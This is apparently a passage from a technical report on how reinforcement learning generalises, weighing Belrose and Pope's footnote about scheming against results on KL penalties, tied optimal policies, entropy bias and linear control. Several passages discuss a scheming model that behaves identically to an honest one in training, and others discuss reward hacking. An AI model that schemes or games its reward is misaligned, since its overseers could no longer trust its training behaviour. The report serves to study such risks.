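| Behaviour in unseen situations | Follows from the function drawn | Undetermined |

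Suppose the French example covers a hundred training prompts, all with β = 0.1. One policy learns to answer everything in French. Another answers those hundred prompts in French and every other prompt as before. Both can match π* on all the training prompts, and training averages the reward and the penalty over those prompts only, so both have the same J. On a new prompt, however, the first answers in French more than 99% of the time and the second 1% of the time. Belrose and Pope's argument needs a reason to expect one of these policies over the other. "Always answer in French" has the shorter description, and a simplicity bias like the one in the supervised experiments might well favour it, but we can't derive the relative odds of the two policies from the formula for π*.

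The same holds for a schemer and an honest model that behave identically throughout training. The KL penalty cannot distinguish them either, because it compares their outputs with the reference policy's only in situations that occur in training.

Levine points out that the action distribution from exact inference is "independent of the parameterization", meaning it doesn't depend on which network represents the policy, or on whether a network does. That independence is useful for designing algorithms, but it is a serious gap for this question, because the simplicity bias that Valle Pérez and colleagues found comes from the parameter-function map, which the derivation leaves out.

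The network matters again when it cannot represent π* exactly. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior may lie outside the distributions a given language model can produce, in which case training targets the nearest one it can. In a toy case from Dymetman, a base model gives five outputs the probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the first three are correct, so conditioning on correctness gives them 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. One candidate policy stays close to this ideal and is right 93% of the time. Another puts 0.88 on a single output and is right 98% of the time. When β falls below about 0.06, the second policy scores higher on the objective, although its distance from the ideal is 0.54, against 0.07 for the first (on a scale where 1 means no overlap). Dymetman argues that as β shrinks, this pressure drives networks that cannot represent the ideal towards a handful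 of correct answers.

Experiments on language models support this. In *ARMOR* (2026), raising β sharply reduced the divergence that the penalty measures. The divergence in the opposite direction, which is large when the trained model has dropped answers that the reference model used to give, fell much more slowly. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) does prove that, with a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives some probability to every action the reference policy might take. But this holds only at the exact optimum, and the probability may be tiny. In the French example, prose and verse together keep less than half a percent of the probability when β = 0.1.

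Replies to Belrose and Pope in the dispute over scheming have mostly addressed counting and simplicity, not the footnote. A point in *counting arguments in ai safety*, an essay from May 2026, still applies to it. The essay describes Bertrand's paradox, in which the chance that a "random" chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how one picks the chord. It concludes that "random" has no meaning until someone specifies the sampling process. KL-penalised reinforcement learning specifies a distribution over outputs, whereas the scheming dispute is about which policies training produces.

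### Training without a penalty

Dymetman cites some recent work that recommends dropping the KL penalty when training language models to reason. Without the penalty, the footnote's argument has to rely on the idea that REINFORCE is generalised imitation.

Without a penalty, the inference no longer has a unique target. If verse also earned a reward of 1 in the French example, any policy that never answers in prose would get the maximum reward, whether it always writes French, always writes verse or mixes them. A very small penalty would select the mixture that keeps the original odds, 90% verse and 10% French. With β at exactly zero, that mixture is no better than the others, so having no penalty differs from the limit of ever smaller penalties. Levine describes a four-legged robot whose reward depended on its speed and not its direction. Standard reinforcement learning produced a policy that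 ran in one arbitrary direction, whereas the optimal policy under the inference objective runs in all directions with equal probability. Which of the tied policies a real run reaches depends on the algorithm and the network.

Korbak and colleagues emphasize a related failure, distribution collapse, in which a language model trained on reward alone produces only its few best-scoring texts. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to the expected-return objective itself. A KL penalty counteracts this pressure but does not remove it.

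Another problem with the imitation reading is that the distribution being imitated depends on an arbitrary constant added to the rewards. In the original French example, REINFORCE without a baseline weights each sampled answer by its reward, so the weighted samples are all French and "imitate a distribution that is 100% French" is a fair description. Adding 1 to every reward leaves the average gradient at the current policy unchanged, but the weighted samples become 89% prose, 9% verse and 2% French. Subtracting the average reward of 0.01 also leaves the average gradient unchanged. This is the case the footnote describes, where answers with less than the expected reward count negatively. The weights become −0.01 for prose, −0.01 for verse and 0.99 for French. Multiplied by the probabilities of the three answers, they come to −0.0090, −0.0009 and +0.0099, which sum to zero. A probability distribution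 can't have negative entries or sum to zero, so in this case the policy has no distribution to imitate.

Levine makes the same point about methods that turn rewards directly into imitation weights, which work only when the rewards are positive. Even with positive rewards, imitation and reinforcement learning can lead to opposite behaviour. In his example, actions lie on a line, with a high reward at −1 and +1 and a low one at 0, and the policy can place only a single bump of probability on the line. Imitating the good actions centres the bump at 0, the worst choice, while reinforcement learning settles on one of the good actions. This happens because supervised learning averages the mismatch over the target's samples, which pushes the policy to cover all of them. Reinforcement learning averages over the policy's own samples, so the policy can miss a good action that it seldom tries.

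This dependence on the policy's own samples persists even with a KL penalty. Suppose an answer has probability one in a million under π0 and is the only answer that earns a reward, which is 1. With β = 0.05, π* gives it a probability of 99.8%. But a learner that samples its own answers would need about a million tries on average to see it once, and until then no reward would push the policy towards it.

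Many algorithms do use a KL penalty or limit, but they measure KL from the policy's previous version instead of its starting point. Levine observes that each update then solves a small penalised problem, even though the method as a whole doesn't aim for a penalised optimum. If every round reached its own optimum, the effects would multiply. With β = 1 in each round, four rounds would take the French answer to 36%, the same as a single penalty of 0.25, and ten rounds would take it past 99%. The strength of the "evidence" therefore depends on when training stops. Similarly, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) remarks that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping early at a chosen KL distance. An algorithm without an explicit penalty may then behave somewhat as if it had one, which gives the footnote some support.

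### A posterior over policies

The claim becomes more useful if it is about whole policies. Let q be a distribution over policies f, let P(f) be the function prior and let R(f) be the expected return of f. Nothing in the derivation of π* required x to be an output, so the q that maximises E_{f ~ q}[R(f)] − β KL(q, P) is

q*(f) = P(f) exp(R(f)/β) / Z.

This is the same kind of posterior as in the supervised experiments, but it uses return instead of a perfect fit. Belrose and Pope would have the link they need if many policy-gradient runs from random starting points ended at each policy with roughly this probability. Training would then favour simple policies to the extent that P(f) does.

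A single run of policy gradient doesn't maximise that objective. It adjusts one policy, and any KL penalty compares that policy's outputs with the reference policy's, not policies with the function prior. This doesn't refute the claim, since SGD on labelled data also has no term that pulls it towards P(f), yet it matched the posterior closely on clean data. Mingard and colleagues attribute that match to differences in parameter-space volume. These could matter for policies too, but someone has to test this with many runs on the same task, as they did for SGD. Researchers have studied a posterior over policy parameters in a gridworld, a small grid of squares that an agent moves around.

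The test would have to include tied rewards, noisy returns and data that change with the policy, because the match may not hold under those conditions.

For language models the prior must also change, because training starts from a pretrained network. A posterior over outputs could plausibly become one over policies. A pretrained model has learned from many writers and may work roughly like a mixture of them, including one who prefers French. If rewarding French answers makes that writer more likely, the change affects every prompt, and the model generalises as though it had inferred who was writing. If training only ties French to particular features of the training prompts, answers to prompts without those features do not change. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as setting the log-likelihood, and the proof by Korbak and colleagues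 supports that reading for outputs. The proof does not show whether updates really move weight between writers, which depends on the network's internals.

Even if reinforcement learning did produce a posterior, that would give only limited assurance about how the policy behaves. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) studied a base policy that is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy, which is a favourable case for the argument. They conclude that a KL constraint to such a base policy does not reliably control an advanced reinforcement-learning agent. This is less surprising given how small the KL penalty can be. If a policy always produces an output with a one-in-a-million prior probability, its penalty is only about 14β. With β = 0.05 that is about 0.7, which a reward of 1 outweighs.

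## Tied optimal actions: which one does policy gradient choose?

Without a KL penalty, tied optimal actions leave the objective with no unique optimum, and most convergence proofs do not show which optimum a run reaches. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) handles ties by tracking the total probability of the optimal actions, so its guarantee does not cover how that probability is divided among them. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) assumes that no two actions have the same average reward, as much earlier work does.

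### Three actions, two of them equally good

The example below is an original calculation for this report. A policy chooses among three actions in a single state. Actions 1 and 2 give a reward of 1, and action 3 gives 0. Each action has an adjustable score θ, and a softmax makes its probability proportional to exp(θ). The probabilities start at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), so the average reward starts at 0.8. Training follows the exact gradient in continuous time, so there is no sampling noise.

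| Training method | Initial push on the three scores | Final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | +0.10, +0.06, −0.16 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Natural policy gradient | +0.20, +0.20, −0.80 | (0.625, 0.375, 0) |
| Supervised learning, labels split evenly between actions 1 and 2 | 0, +0.20, −0.20 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

Policy gradient pushes each score by the action's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's average reward. Actions 1 and 2 always have the same advantage, but action 1 is more probable, so its score rises faster. Write p_i for the probability of action i. The advantage of a good action equals p_3, so its score rises at the rate p_i·p_3, where p_i is exp(θ_i) divided by a normalising sum Z. Multiplying that rate by exp(−θ_i) gives p_3/Z, which is the same for both good actions. The product is also the speed at which exp(−θ_i) shrinks. So exp(−θ_1) and exp(−θ_2)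 shrink at the same speed, and the difference

exp(−θ_2) − exp(−θ_1)

stays constant throughout training. If each score starts at the logarithm of its action's probability, the constant is 1/0.3 − 1/0.5 = 4/3.

Since exp(−θ_1) is always positive, exp(−θ_2) can never fall below 4/3, so θ_2 is bounded above. The updates to the three parameters always sum to zero, so as θ_3 falls without limit, θ_1 must rise without limit, and the probability of action 2 goes to zero. The policy converges to (1, 0, 0), although dropping action 2 does not increase the expected reward.

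Convergence to action 1 is very slow. With a learning rate of 1, action 3 falls to 1% after about 63 units of time, when the policy is about (0.78, 0.21, 0.01), and to 0.1% after about 570, when the policy is about (0.90, 0.10, 0.001). Action 2 takes about 70,000 units to drop below 1%. The updates to both good actions contain the factor p_3, so the pressure separating them fades as action 3 becomes rare. A run that stops once it earns 99% of the reward would still use both good actions.

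Natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the action probabilities, not the parameters. With one score per action, this cancels the factor p_i, so each score changes at a rate equal to its action's advantage. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves the general version, in which the update in a situation also doesn't depend on how often the policy visits it. The scores of actions 1 and 2 change at the same rate, so their odds stay at 5:3 while action 3 dies out exponentially, reaching 1% after about 3.2 units of time. The policy converges to the starting policy conditioned on earning the reward, which is also what a KL penalty gives as it shrinks to zero.

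*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves that at every time t, the continuous version of natural policy gradient is exactly at the policy that maximises return minus 1/t times the KL divergence from the starting policy. Stopping at time 10 therefore has the same effect as a KL penalty with β = 0.1. As training continues, the method converges to whichever optimal policy has the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy, averaged over the situations that the optimal policy visits. The proof assumes that the policy has separate action probabilities for each situation and that every policy visits every situation with some probability, so it does not cover neural networks, whose parameters affect many situations at once.

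Supervised learning pushes each action's score by the action's share of the labels minus its current probability. Action 1 starts at its label share of one half, so its score doesn't change at first, while action 2's score rises by as much as action 3's falls. The only policy that matches the labels is (0.5, 0.5, 0), whatever the starting policy, because the dataset fixes the split between the two optimal actions. If the labels were instead successful actions sampled from the starting policy, actions 1 and 2 would appear in the ratio 5:3, and supervised learning would end at the same policy as natural policy gradient.

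### Whole policies and sampling noise

The calculation involves no measure of complexity. Policy gradient amplifies whichever tied action starts with more probability, whatever the source of that difference. If the source is a simplicity bias in the starting network, policy gradient would exaggerate that bias.

The same mathematics applies if the options are whole policies. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analysed a model that behaves like a mixture of fixed policies whose softmax weights are adjusted by training. They proved that under the exact gradient, the weights of policies with less than the maximum reward go to zero. They also proved that if two policies both have the maximum reward, the ratio of the initially larger weight to the smaller one keeps growing. To their knowledge, the second result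 is new.

Suppose actions 1 and 2 in the example stand for an honest policy and a schemer that earn the same training reward. Odds of 5:3 in favour of the honest policy would grow to more than 9:1 by the time the mixture of the two earned 99.9% of the reward. The schemer would gain as much if it started with the same lead. This holds only if training changes the weights of the mixture but not the policies themselves, and an ordinary network has no separate score for each policy it could follow.

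Real training also estimates the gradient from samples. If actions 1 and 2 started out equally probable, the exact gradient would keep them equal and end at (0.5, 0.5, 0). *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) showed that sampled training does not keep them equal, using GRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that compares each sampled output with the others in its group. In a small test with a softmax policy and three correct outputs, GRPO collapsed onto the output that started out most probable, and from an equal start it collapsed onto an arbitrary one. One correct output appears more often in a batch by chance, the update raises its probability, and it then appears even more often. A correct output is unlikely to recover once its probability falls far below one divided by the group size.

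*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves a stronger result for REINFORCE and GRPO when choosing between discrete options. Without a KL penalty, the sampled updates drive the policy to a single option with probability 1. For REINFORCE without a baseline, this can happen even after the policy has stopped making mistakes. Sampling a rewarded action still raises its probability, and although these updates cancel on average, the policy drifts randomly until one action has all the probability. An appropriate baseline would make these updates zero, so in a tie the choice of baseline can change where a run ends.

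An entropy bonus acts as a uniform prior over actions and breaks the tie the other way. Lochab and colleagues state that for a small enough bonus, the unique optimum spreads its probability evenly over the correct answers and gives none to wrong ones. The claim about wrong answers is only approximately true. In the three-action example with a bonus of strength 0.1, the exact optimum gives action 3 a probability of about 0.002%.

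### A preference for high-entropy optimal policies

Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021), in *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, proved that an actor-critic algorithm can keep choosing among tied optimal actions without an entropy bonus. Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) alongside a second model (the critic) that estimates the expected return from taking each action in each situation. Their critic uses temporal-difference learning, which moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step. Both models are linear. Each situation is represented as a list of numbers, which the actor multiplies by a matrix of weights to get one score per action. The weights start at zero, so all k actions are equally probable at first. The algorithm uses no regularisation or forced exploration, and it learns from a single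 unbroken trajectory.

Let π* be the optimal policy with the highest entropy, which chooses uniformly among the optimal actions in each situation. Let π_i be the actor after i updates, V(π) the expected return of a policy π, γ the discount factor and η the actor's step size. For a budget of t updates and suitably chosen step sizes, the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − t^(−1/8),

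KL(π*, π_i) + η(1 − γ) Σ_{j<i} [V(π*) − V(π_j)] ≤ ln k + 1/(1 − γ)²

at every update i and from every starting situation. The KL divergence is an average over the situations that π* visits. Neither term on the left can be negative, so the inequality limits both of them. The limit on the second term means that the policies approach the optimal return on average. The limit on the first means that the actor never strays far from π* at any point in training.

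The reason lies in how the actor updates. It adds η times the critic's estimates to the scores, which is the same as choosing the new policy to maximise estimated value minus 1/η times the KL divergence from the old policy. Optimisation theorists call an update of this form mirror descent. Write Q(a) for the estimated value of action a. The update multiplies each action's probability by exp(ηQ(a)) and rescales, and if we put this into the definition of the KL divergence, we get

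change in KL(π*, π_i) ≤ −η × [average Q under π* − average Q under π_i] + a term of order η².

If the critic is accurate, the bracket, averaged over the situations π* visits, equals (1 − γ) times the gap in return between π* and π_i, which is never negative because π* is optimal. So apart from the small term and the critic's errors, each update brings the actor closer to π* or leaves its distance unchanged. The usual analysis of such methods drops the KL term because only the return matters there. Hu and colleagues keep the term and derive the bias from it.

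This argument would work with any optimal policy in place of π*, so mirror descent alone doesn't explain the preference for high entropy. The preference comes from the uniform start, because the optimal policy with the highest entropy is also the nearest to uniform in KL divergence. When each situation has its own scores, the actor's update is identical to natural policy gradient. In the three-action example, that method reaches (0.5, 0.5, 0) from a uniform start but (0.625, 0.375, 0) from the original one. It reaches an optimal policy close to its starting policy, which for a pretrained network would not be uniform. Ordinary policy gradient lacks this property, since it converges to (1, 0, 0).

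The theorem also allows a policy to be quite skewed. With three actions and γ near zero, the right-hand side is about 2.1, and a policy that split two tied actions 99.6% to 0.4% would satisfy the bound. With γ = 0.9 it is about 101, which rules out very little in practice. Hu and colleagues call this bias weak, meaning that the policy stays within some distance of π* but need not converge to it. Müller and Cayci do identify the limit, but for exact updates in continuous time.

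The assumptions are strong. There must be finitely many situations and actions, and rewards and transitions must be linear functions of the features, so that a linear critic can represent the true value of any policy. At least one optimal policy must be able to get from any situation to any other, because the learner has only one trajectory and no resets. This last assumption excludes situations that training never reaches, which matter most for scheming. Other researchers have studied such situations for policy gradient in linear control.

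Guaranteeing a return within ε of the best takes on the order of 1/ε^16 steps, or 10^16 for ε = 0.1, before constants. Hu and colleagues warn that the constants can also be large. Their example is a combination lock that opens only after n correct actions in a row. A policy that gets each action right with probability 1 − 1/n opens it about one time in three. Another policy within a bounded KL divergence of the first may open it only once in 2^n tries, or about one in a million for n = 20.

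### High entropy and simple functions

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over actions within one situation, while complexity depends on how the policy's behaviour varies from one situation to the next. A policy that always takes action 1 has zero entropy and is as simple as a function can be. A policy that assigns one of two actions to each of a hundred situations in a fixed random pattern also has zero entropy, but it takes about 100 bits to describe.

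A preference for entropy can even lead to the more complicated function. Suppose there are a hundred situations with two actions each. Action 1 is always optimal, and in 50 situations scattered at random, action 2 is equally good. "Always take action 1" is then an optimal policy with a one-line description. The optimal policy with the highest entropy randomises in exactly those 50 situations, and specifying which ones takes about 96 bits. The first policy is simpler by nearly all measures, but the actor that Hu and colleagues analysed would stay near the second.

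The entropy of the actions may also be a poor guide to how varied the system's outputs are. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback in flow-based generators, which turn random noise into an output in many small steps. A preset noise schedule keeps the policy's entropy constant during training, yet the outputs collapse towards a single high-reward type.

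### Smoothness and flat regions in trained networks

High entropy early in training could still lead to simpler functions by some indirect route. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such an effect with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. The tasks were to control two chaotic systems, the Lorenz equations and the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation. The researchers trained ten small networks at each of five initial strengths of the entropy bonus, including zero. Every bonus shrank to zero over the first quarter of training, and all the networks then pursued the same objective, so any lasting difference between the groups must come from that first quarter.

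The researchers trained policies without noise, then added noise to their observations and measured how much performance dropped relative to each policy's noiseless performance. They also measured complexity in two ways. The first was the product of the sizes of the network's weight matrices, which limits how fast the output can change with the input. The second was the trace of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the action probabilities respond to small changes in the parameters.

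On the Lorenz system, a stronger initial entropy bonus gave more robust policies and smaller weight products over the whole range. On the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, both measures improved up to a threshold and got worse at the strongest bonus. Less robust policies tended to have larger Fisher traces, so robustness and smoothness moved together in both systems. The bonus also changes which data the policy collects, and the experiment doesn't separate that from a direct effect on the network. The weight product is close to Belrose and Pope's notion of simplicity, but it doesn't measure program length.

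A preference for flat regions of parameter space, where small parameter changes barely affect the return, is another candidate for a simplicity bias, because flat regions take up more volume. Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, call a solution flat to radius E if no parameter change smaller than E alters its expected return. They argue that such a policy also tolerates disturbances to its actions. A small parameter change shifts the average action by roughly the change multiplied by the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the action with respect to the parameters. If no such parameter change alters the return, the resulting shifts in action shouldn't either. Their formula gives only an upper limit on the size of the tolerated disturbance, the norm of the Jacobian times E plus smaller terms, so it doesn't guarantee any minimum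 robustness.

Their experiments compared ordinary PPO with a version that uses sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to seek flat regions. At each step, SAM finds the nearby parameters with the worst performance and follows the gradient computed there. They trained five runs of each method on three simulated walking robots and averaged 100 test runs per evaluation. The table shows the return with and without random noise added to the actions (standard deviation 0.2), and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is high where the return surface curves sharply.

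| Robot and method in Lee and Yoon | Return without noise | Return with action noise | Largest Hessian eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 4,758 | 1,469 | 15,193 |
| HalfCheetah, SAM + PPO | 6,523 | 4,949 | 276 |
| Hopper, PPO | 3,217 | 1,467 | 131 |
| Hopper, SAM + PPO | 3,766 | 2,312 | 81 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4,883 | 607 | 7,240 |
| Walker2d, SAM + PPO | 5,129 | 2,033 | 272 |

Walker2d gives the fairest comparison, because PPO and its SAM version score within about 5% of each other without noise. With noise, the flat solution found with SAM kept 40% of its return and the ordinary PPO solution kept 12%. When Lee and Yoon instead made the robot's torso 20% heavier, PPO's return fell from 4,957 to 782, while the return of the SAM version rose slightly. HalfCheetah doesn't show a choice between equally good policies, because SAM also raised the noiseless return there by more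 than a third.

These results support a link between flatness and robustness, but not the idea that policy gradient finds flat regions on its own, since on two of the three robots PPO ended at points with eigenvalues more than 25 times as high as SAM's. Flatness of the return also cannot break the kind of tie in the three-action example, because once the policy has stopped choosing action 3, the return is perfectly flat along the direction that moves probability between actions 1 and 2. A flat solution may not be the simpler one either. In a navigation task, PPO learned to take the shortest path through a narrow gap between two obstacles, while the SAM version took a safer detour. The detour is more robust, but a direct path is probably easier to describe.

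Later work uses flatness to reduce reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the reward measure without doing what its designers wanted. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adapts Lee and Yoon's proposition, assuming that both the measured reward and the true reward change smoothly. It penalises large gradients when training language models. *Reward Sharpness Aware Fine Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that, for image generators, flattening the reward with respect to both the inputs and the parameters reduces reward hacking more than flattening it with respect to either alone. In both papers, the preference for flat regions comes from a term or procedure that the researchers added to training.

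## Linear control: what a controller does in states it never started from

The high-entropy theorem assumed that the learner could get from any state to any other. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, studied training that starts from too few states to determine what the policy should do everywhere. They examined how well the learned policy performs from other starting states, which they call extrapolation. Their setting is simple enough for proofs, and they show that the solution training reaches depends on the states the policy visited while it still performed poorly.

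### A control problem with infinitely many best answers

The linear quadratic regulator is a standard problem in control engineering. The state x_h is a list of D numbers, such as positions and speeds, and the controller chooses a control u_h at each step. The state then changes by the rule

x_h = A x_{h−1} + B u_{h−1},

where the matrix A describes what the system does on its own and B describes the effect of the control. The cost over steps 0 to H is

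Σ_h (x_hᵀ Q x_h + u_hᵀ R u_h).

Q sets the penalty for being away from zero, and R the penalty for effort. The controller is a single matrix K, with u_h = K x_h, so the entries of K are the policy's parameters. Training starts from K = 0 (no control) and repeatedly takes a small gradient step on K to reduce the average cost over a set S of starting states.

Most theoretical work on this problem assumes that effort has a price and that the starting states cover every direction. Only one K is then optimal, and there is nothing for an implicit bias to choose between. Razin and colleagues drop both assumptions. They set R to zero, leave at least one direction out of S, and let the control push the state in any direction. With Q equal to the identity matrix, the cost becomes

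J(K; S) = average over x_0 in S of Σ_{h=0}^{H} ‖(A + BK)^h x_0‖².

The term for h = 0 doesn't depend on K. All the others vanish if and only if (A + BK)x_0 = 0 for every starting state x_0, which means that the controller brings the state to zero in one step. This fixes K's response to the starting states and their linear combinations. K's response to directions orthogonal to S can be anything without changing the training cost.

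Razin and colleagues measure extrapolation on a set U of perpendicular unit-length states that covers exactly the directions missing from S. The optimality measure is the average of ‖(A + BK)x‖² over the states x in U, so it is zero when the controller brings every state in U to zero in one step. The cost measure is the average cost from the states in U minus the lowest possible cost, so it also counts later steps in the trajectory. They divide each measure by its value for a baseline controller that is optimal from S and applies no control to the states in U. A ratio of 1 means no extrapolation, and 0 means perfect extrapolation.

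### Two axes

This example is a calculation made for this report. The state is two-dimensional, with axes e1 = (1, 0) and e2 = (0, 1). B is the identity, and every episode starts from e1. The cost covers steps 0 to 2, K starts at 0, and training follows the exact gradient in continuous time (gradient flow).

Suppose first that A maps each axis to itself. The state then never leaves the first axis, so the training cost does not depend on K's response to e2. The control for e2 stays at zero, as in the baseline.

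Now suppose that A swaps the axes. Let w be the length of the state one step after starting from e1, and v the length one step after starting from e2. Both begin at 1, and v² is the squared error on e2 relative to the baseline. An episode goes from e1 to w·e2 and then to wv·e1, so its cost is 1 + w² + w²v². Gradient flow gives

dw/dt = −2w(1 + v²) and dv/dt = −2w²v.

Once w reaches zero, the cost is minimal whatever the value of v. Until then, the episode still passes through the second axis, and a smaller v reduces the cost of the last step, so training lowers v too. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that w²/2 − v²/2 − ln v stays at its starting value of zero. Training ends at w = 0, so ln v + v²/2 = 0 and v is about 0.753. The squared error on e2 is then about 0.57 of the baseline.

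The result also depends on the step size. One large step of size 1/4 takes w from 1 to 0 and v from 1 to 0.5, because the gradient for v keeps its initial value for the whole step instead of shrinking with w.

| Controller in the two-axis example | Squared error on e2, relative to baseline | Sum of squared entries of K |
|---|---|---|
| Axes stay in place, gradient flow | 1 | 1 |
| Axes swap, baseline controller | 1 | 1 |
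| Axes swap, gradient flow | 0.57 | 1.06 |
| Axes swap, one step of size 1/4 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Axes swap, perfect extrapolation | 0 | 2 |

All five controllers have the lowest possible training cost.

### No extrapolation without exploration

Razin and colleagues proved that the first result in the example is general. Each gradient step adds to K a matrix whose rows are combinations of states that the current controller visited. Since K starts at zero, its rows always lie in the span of the visited states, and K outputs exactly zero control in any state perpendicular to all of them. If the states visited in training all lie in the span of S, the optimality measure equals the baseline's at every step. When A and B are both the identity, the visited states stay in that span for every choice of S, and the cost measure stays at H, the full cost of leaving the state where it is.

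By exploration they mean the overlap between the visited states and the directions missing from S. To show that enough of it produces extrapolation, they constructed a system in which A moves the state round the axes in a cycle, from e1 to e2 and so on to the last axis and back to e1. Training starts only from e1, and H is a multiple of D. With a particular step size, policy gradient reaches the minimum training cost in one step, and both extrapolation measures are at most

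4(D − 1)² / (H + D)²

times the baseline's. This limit shrinks to zero as the horizon H grows, so extrapolation becomes perfect only for very long episodes. For five axes, their formula for the learned controller gives an average squared error of 30% of the baseline at H = 5 and about 5% at H = 20.

The horizon matters because a control affects every later cost in the episode. The gradient is largest for the response to e1, which has the most steps after it, and smaller for each axis further round the cycle. In a long episode the state goes round many times and these differences become small. The cost function also matters. If only the first axis has a cost, every control in a cycle affects the next cost equally, and extrapolation is perfect at any finite horizon that completes whole cycles. Two training set-ups with the same system and starting state can therefore produce different behaviour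 in untested states because their costs occur at different points.

Real systems are neither the identity nor a neat cycle. Razin and colleagues therefore also analysed a matrix A with random entries, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1/√D. Starting from any non-zero state, the first D states of the uncontrolled system then span the whole space with probability 1, so the exploration condition holds almost automatically. Their theorem states that if H is at least 2 and the step size η is small enough, a single step of policy gradient from one starting state already gives

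expected optimality measure ≤ (1 − η·H(H − 1)/D) × the baseline's expected value.

This result establishes the direction of the effect but almost nothing about its size. The permitted step size shrinks faster than exponentially as H grows, and for D = H = 5 the guaranteed improvement is at most about 1.5 parts in 100 billion. A second version holds with high probability for a single random system instead of on average, but for H = 2 and 90% confidence it requires a state with at least 12,601 dimensions. Neither version covers the cost measure or any step after the first.

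### Why the smallest controller loses

In supervised linear regression with more weights than examples, gradient descent started from zero converges to the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights). Each update is a linear combination of training inputs, so the weights stay in the span of those inputs, which contains only one exact fit. This implicit bias is well understood, and the Euclidean norm is a common measure of a linear model's complexity.

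Policy gradient does not have this bias. Razin and colleagues proved that the optimal controller with the smallest norm is the baseline, which does nothing in unseen directions. In the cyclic system, policy gradient ends at a controller whose squared norm exceeds the minimum by an amount that grows at least in proportion to D. In the two-axis example, the squared norm is 1.06 or 1.25, and the minimum is 1.

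The span argument applies to both regression and policy-gradient training. A regression dataset contains the inputs the programmer chose, while a controller's dataset also contains every state that its earlier, worse versions drove the system into. Those extra states widen the span in which K can move.

Whether this counts against a simplicity bias depends on the measure. Policy gradient learns a more complex controller than necessary by Euclidean norm, and also by matrix rank, since the baseline in the swapped system has rank 1 and the learned controller has rank 2. But "cancel the system's motion everywhere" is a shorter rule than "cancel it on the first axis and do nothing on the second", at least given a description of A, and policy gradient moves part of the way towards the shorter rule. Razin and colleagues leave open whether policy gradient minimises some other complexity measure.

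A second original calculation for this report compares the example with random sampling of parameters, as Mingard and colleagues did for SGD. We draw the four entries of K independently from a Gaussian with a small standard deviation σ and keep only the draws that are optimal from e1. This fixes K's response to e1 but does not change the distribution of its response to e2, so the average squared error on e2 is 1 + 2σ², slightly worse than the baseline.

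Supervised training reproduces this posterior distribution exactly, because when K starts from the same random draw and learns the correct control for e1 from a label, its response to e2 never changes. Policy gradient in the swapped system starts from the same draws and has the same set of optimal controllers, but its runs end close to 0.57. The posterior over policies used in Belrose and Pope's footnote depends only on prior probability and return, not on which states earlier versions of the policy visited, and in this problem those visits determine the outcome. So the claim that training resembles a draw from the prior can be exactly true for supervised learning and false for policy gradient, even with the same parameters and the same prior.

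The departure from the posterior helps here, because the controller learned from the extra states it visited to behave well in states where it never started. The argument doesn't guarantee this for other tasks. In directions that training does not visit, K keeps its initial response, whatever the starting matrix. That response is zero in the theorem because K starts at zero.

### Pendulums and quadcopters

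Razin and colleagues tested the theory on linear systems with five state dimensions, running policy gradient for 100,000 steps. Their step size was 0.001, hundreds of millions of times larger than their theorem allows. Lengthening the horizon from 5 to 8 improved extrapolation, as the cyclic case predicts. Much longer horizons made training unstable, which limited how far they could test this effect.

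They then trained neural networks with four layers of width 50 to control two non-linear systems. One was a pendulum that the controller had to balance upright, 3.14 radians from hanging straight down. Training episodes started from only two positions, half a radian (about 29 degrees) to either side of upright. An untrained controller lets the pendulum fall, so early episodes pass through the lower positions.

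| Starting angle outside training | Final angle, policy gradient | Final angle, non-extrapolating controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 3.10 | 0.00 |
| 0.79 | 3.10 | 0.01 |
| 1.57 | 3.11 | 0.02 |
| 4.71 | 3.17 | 6.27 |
| 5.50 | 3.18 | 6.28 |

All five trajectories under policy gradient ended within about two degrees of upright and almost at rest, even the one that began hanging straight down. Razin and colleagues trained the non-extrapolating controller, also a network, with an extra term that rewarded it for leaving the pendulum hanging when the pendulum started from these positions. It balanced the pendulum from both training positions as well as the ordinary network did. As in Goldstein's supervised experiments, ordinary training does not find the bad solution, even though that solution fits the training problem.

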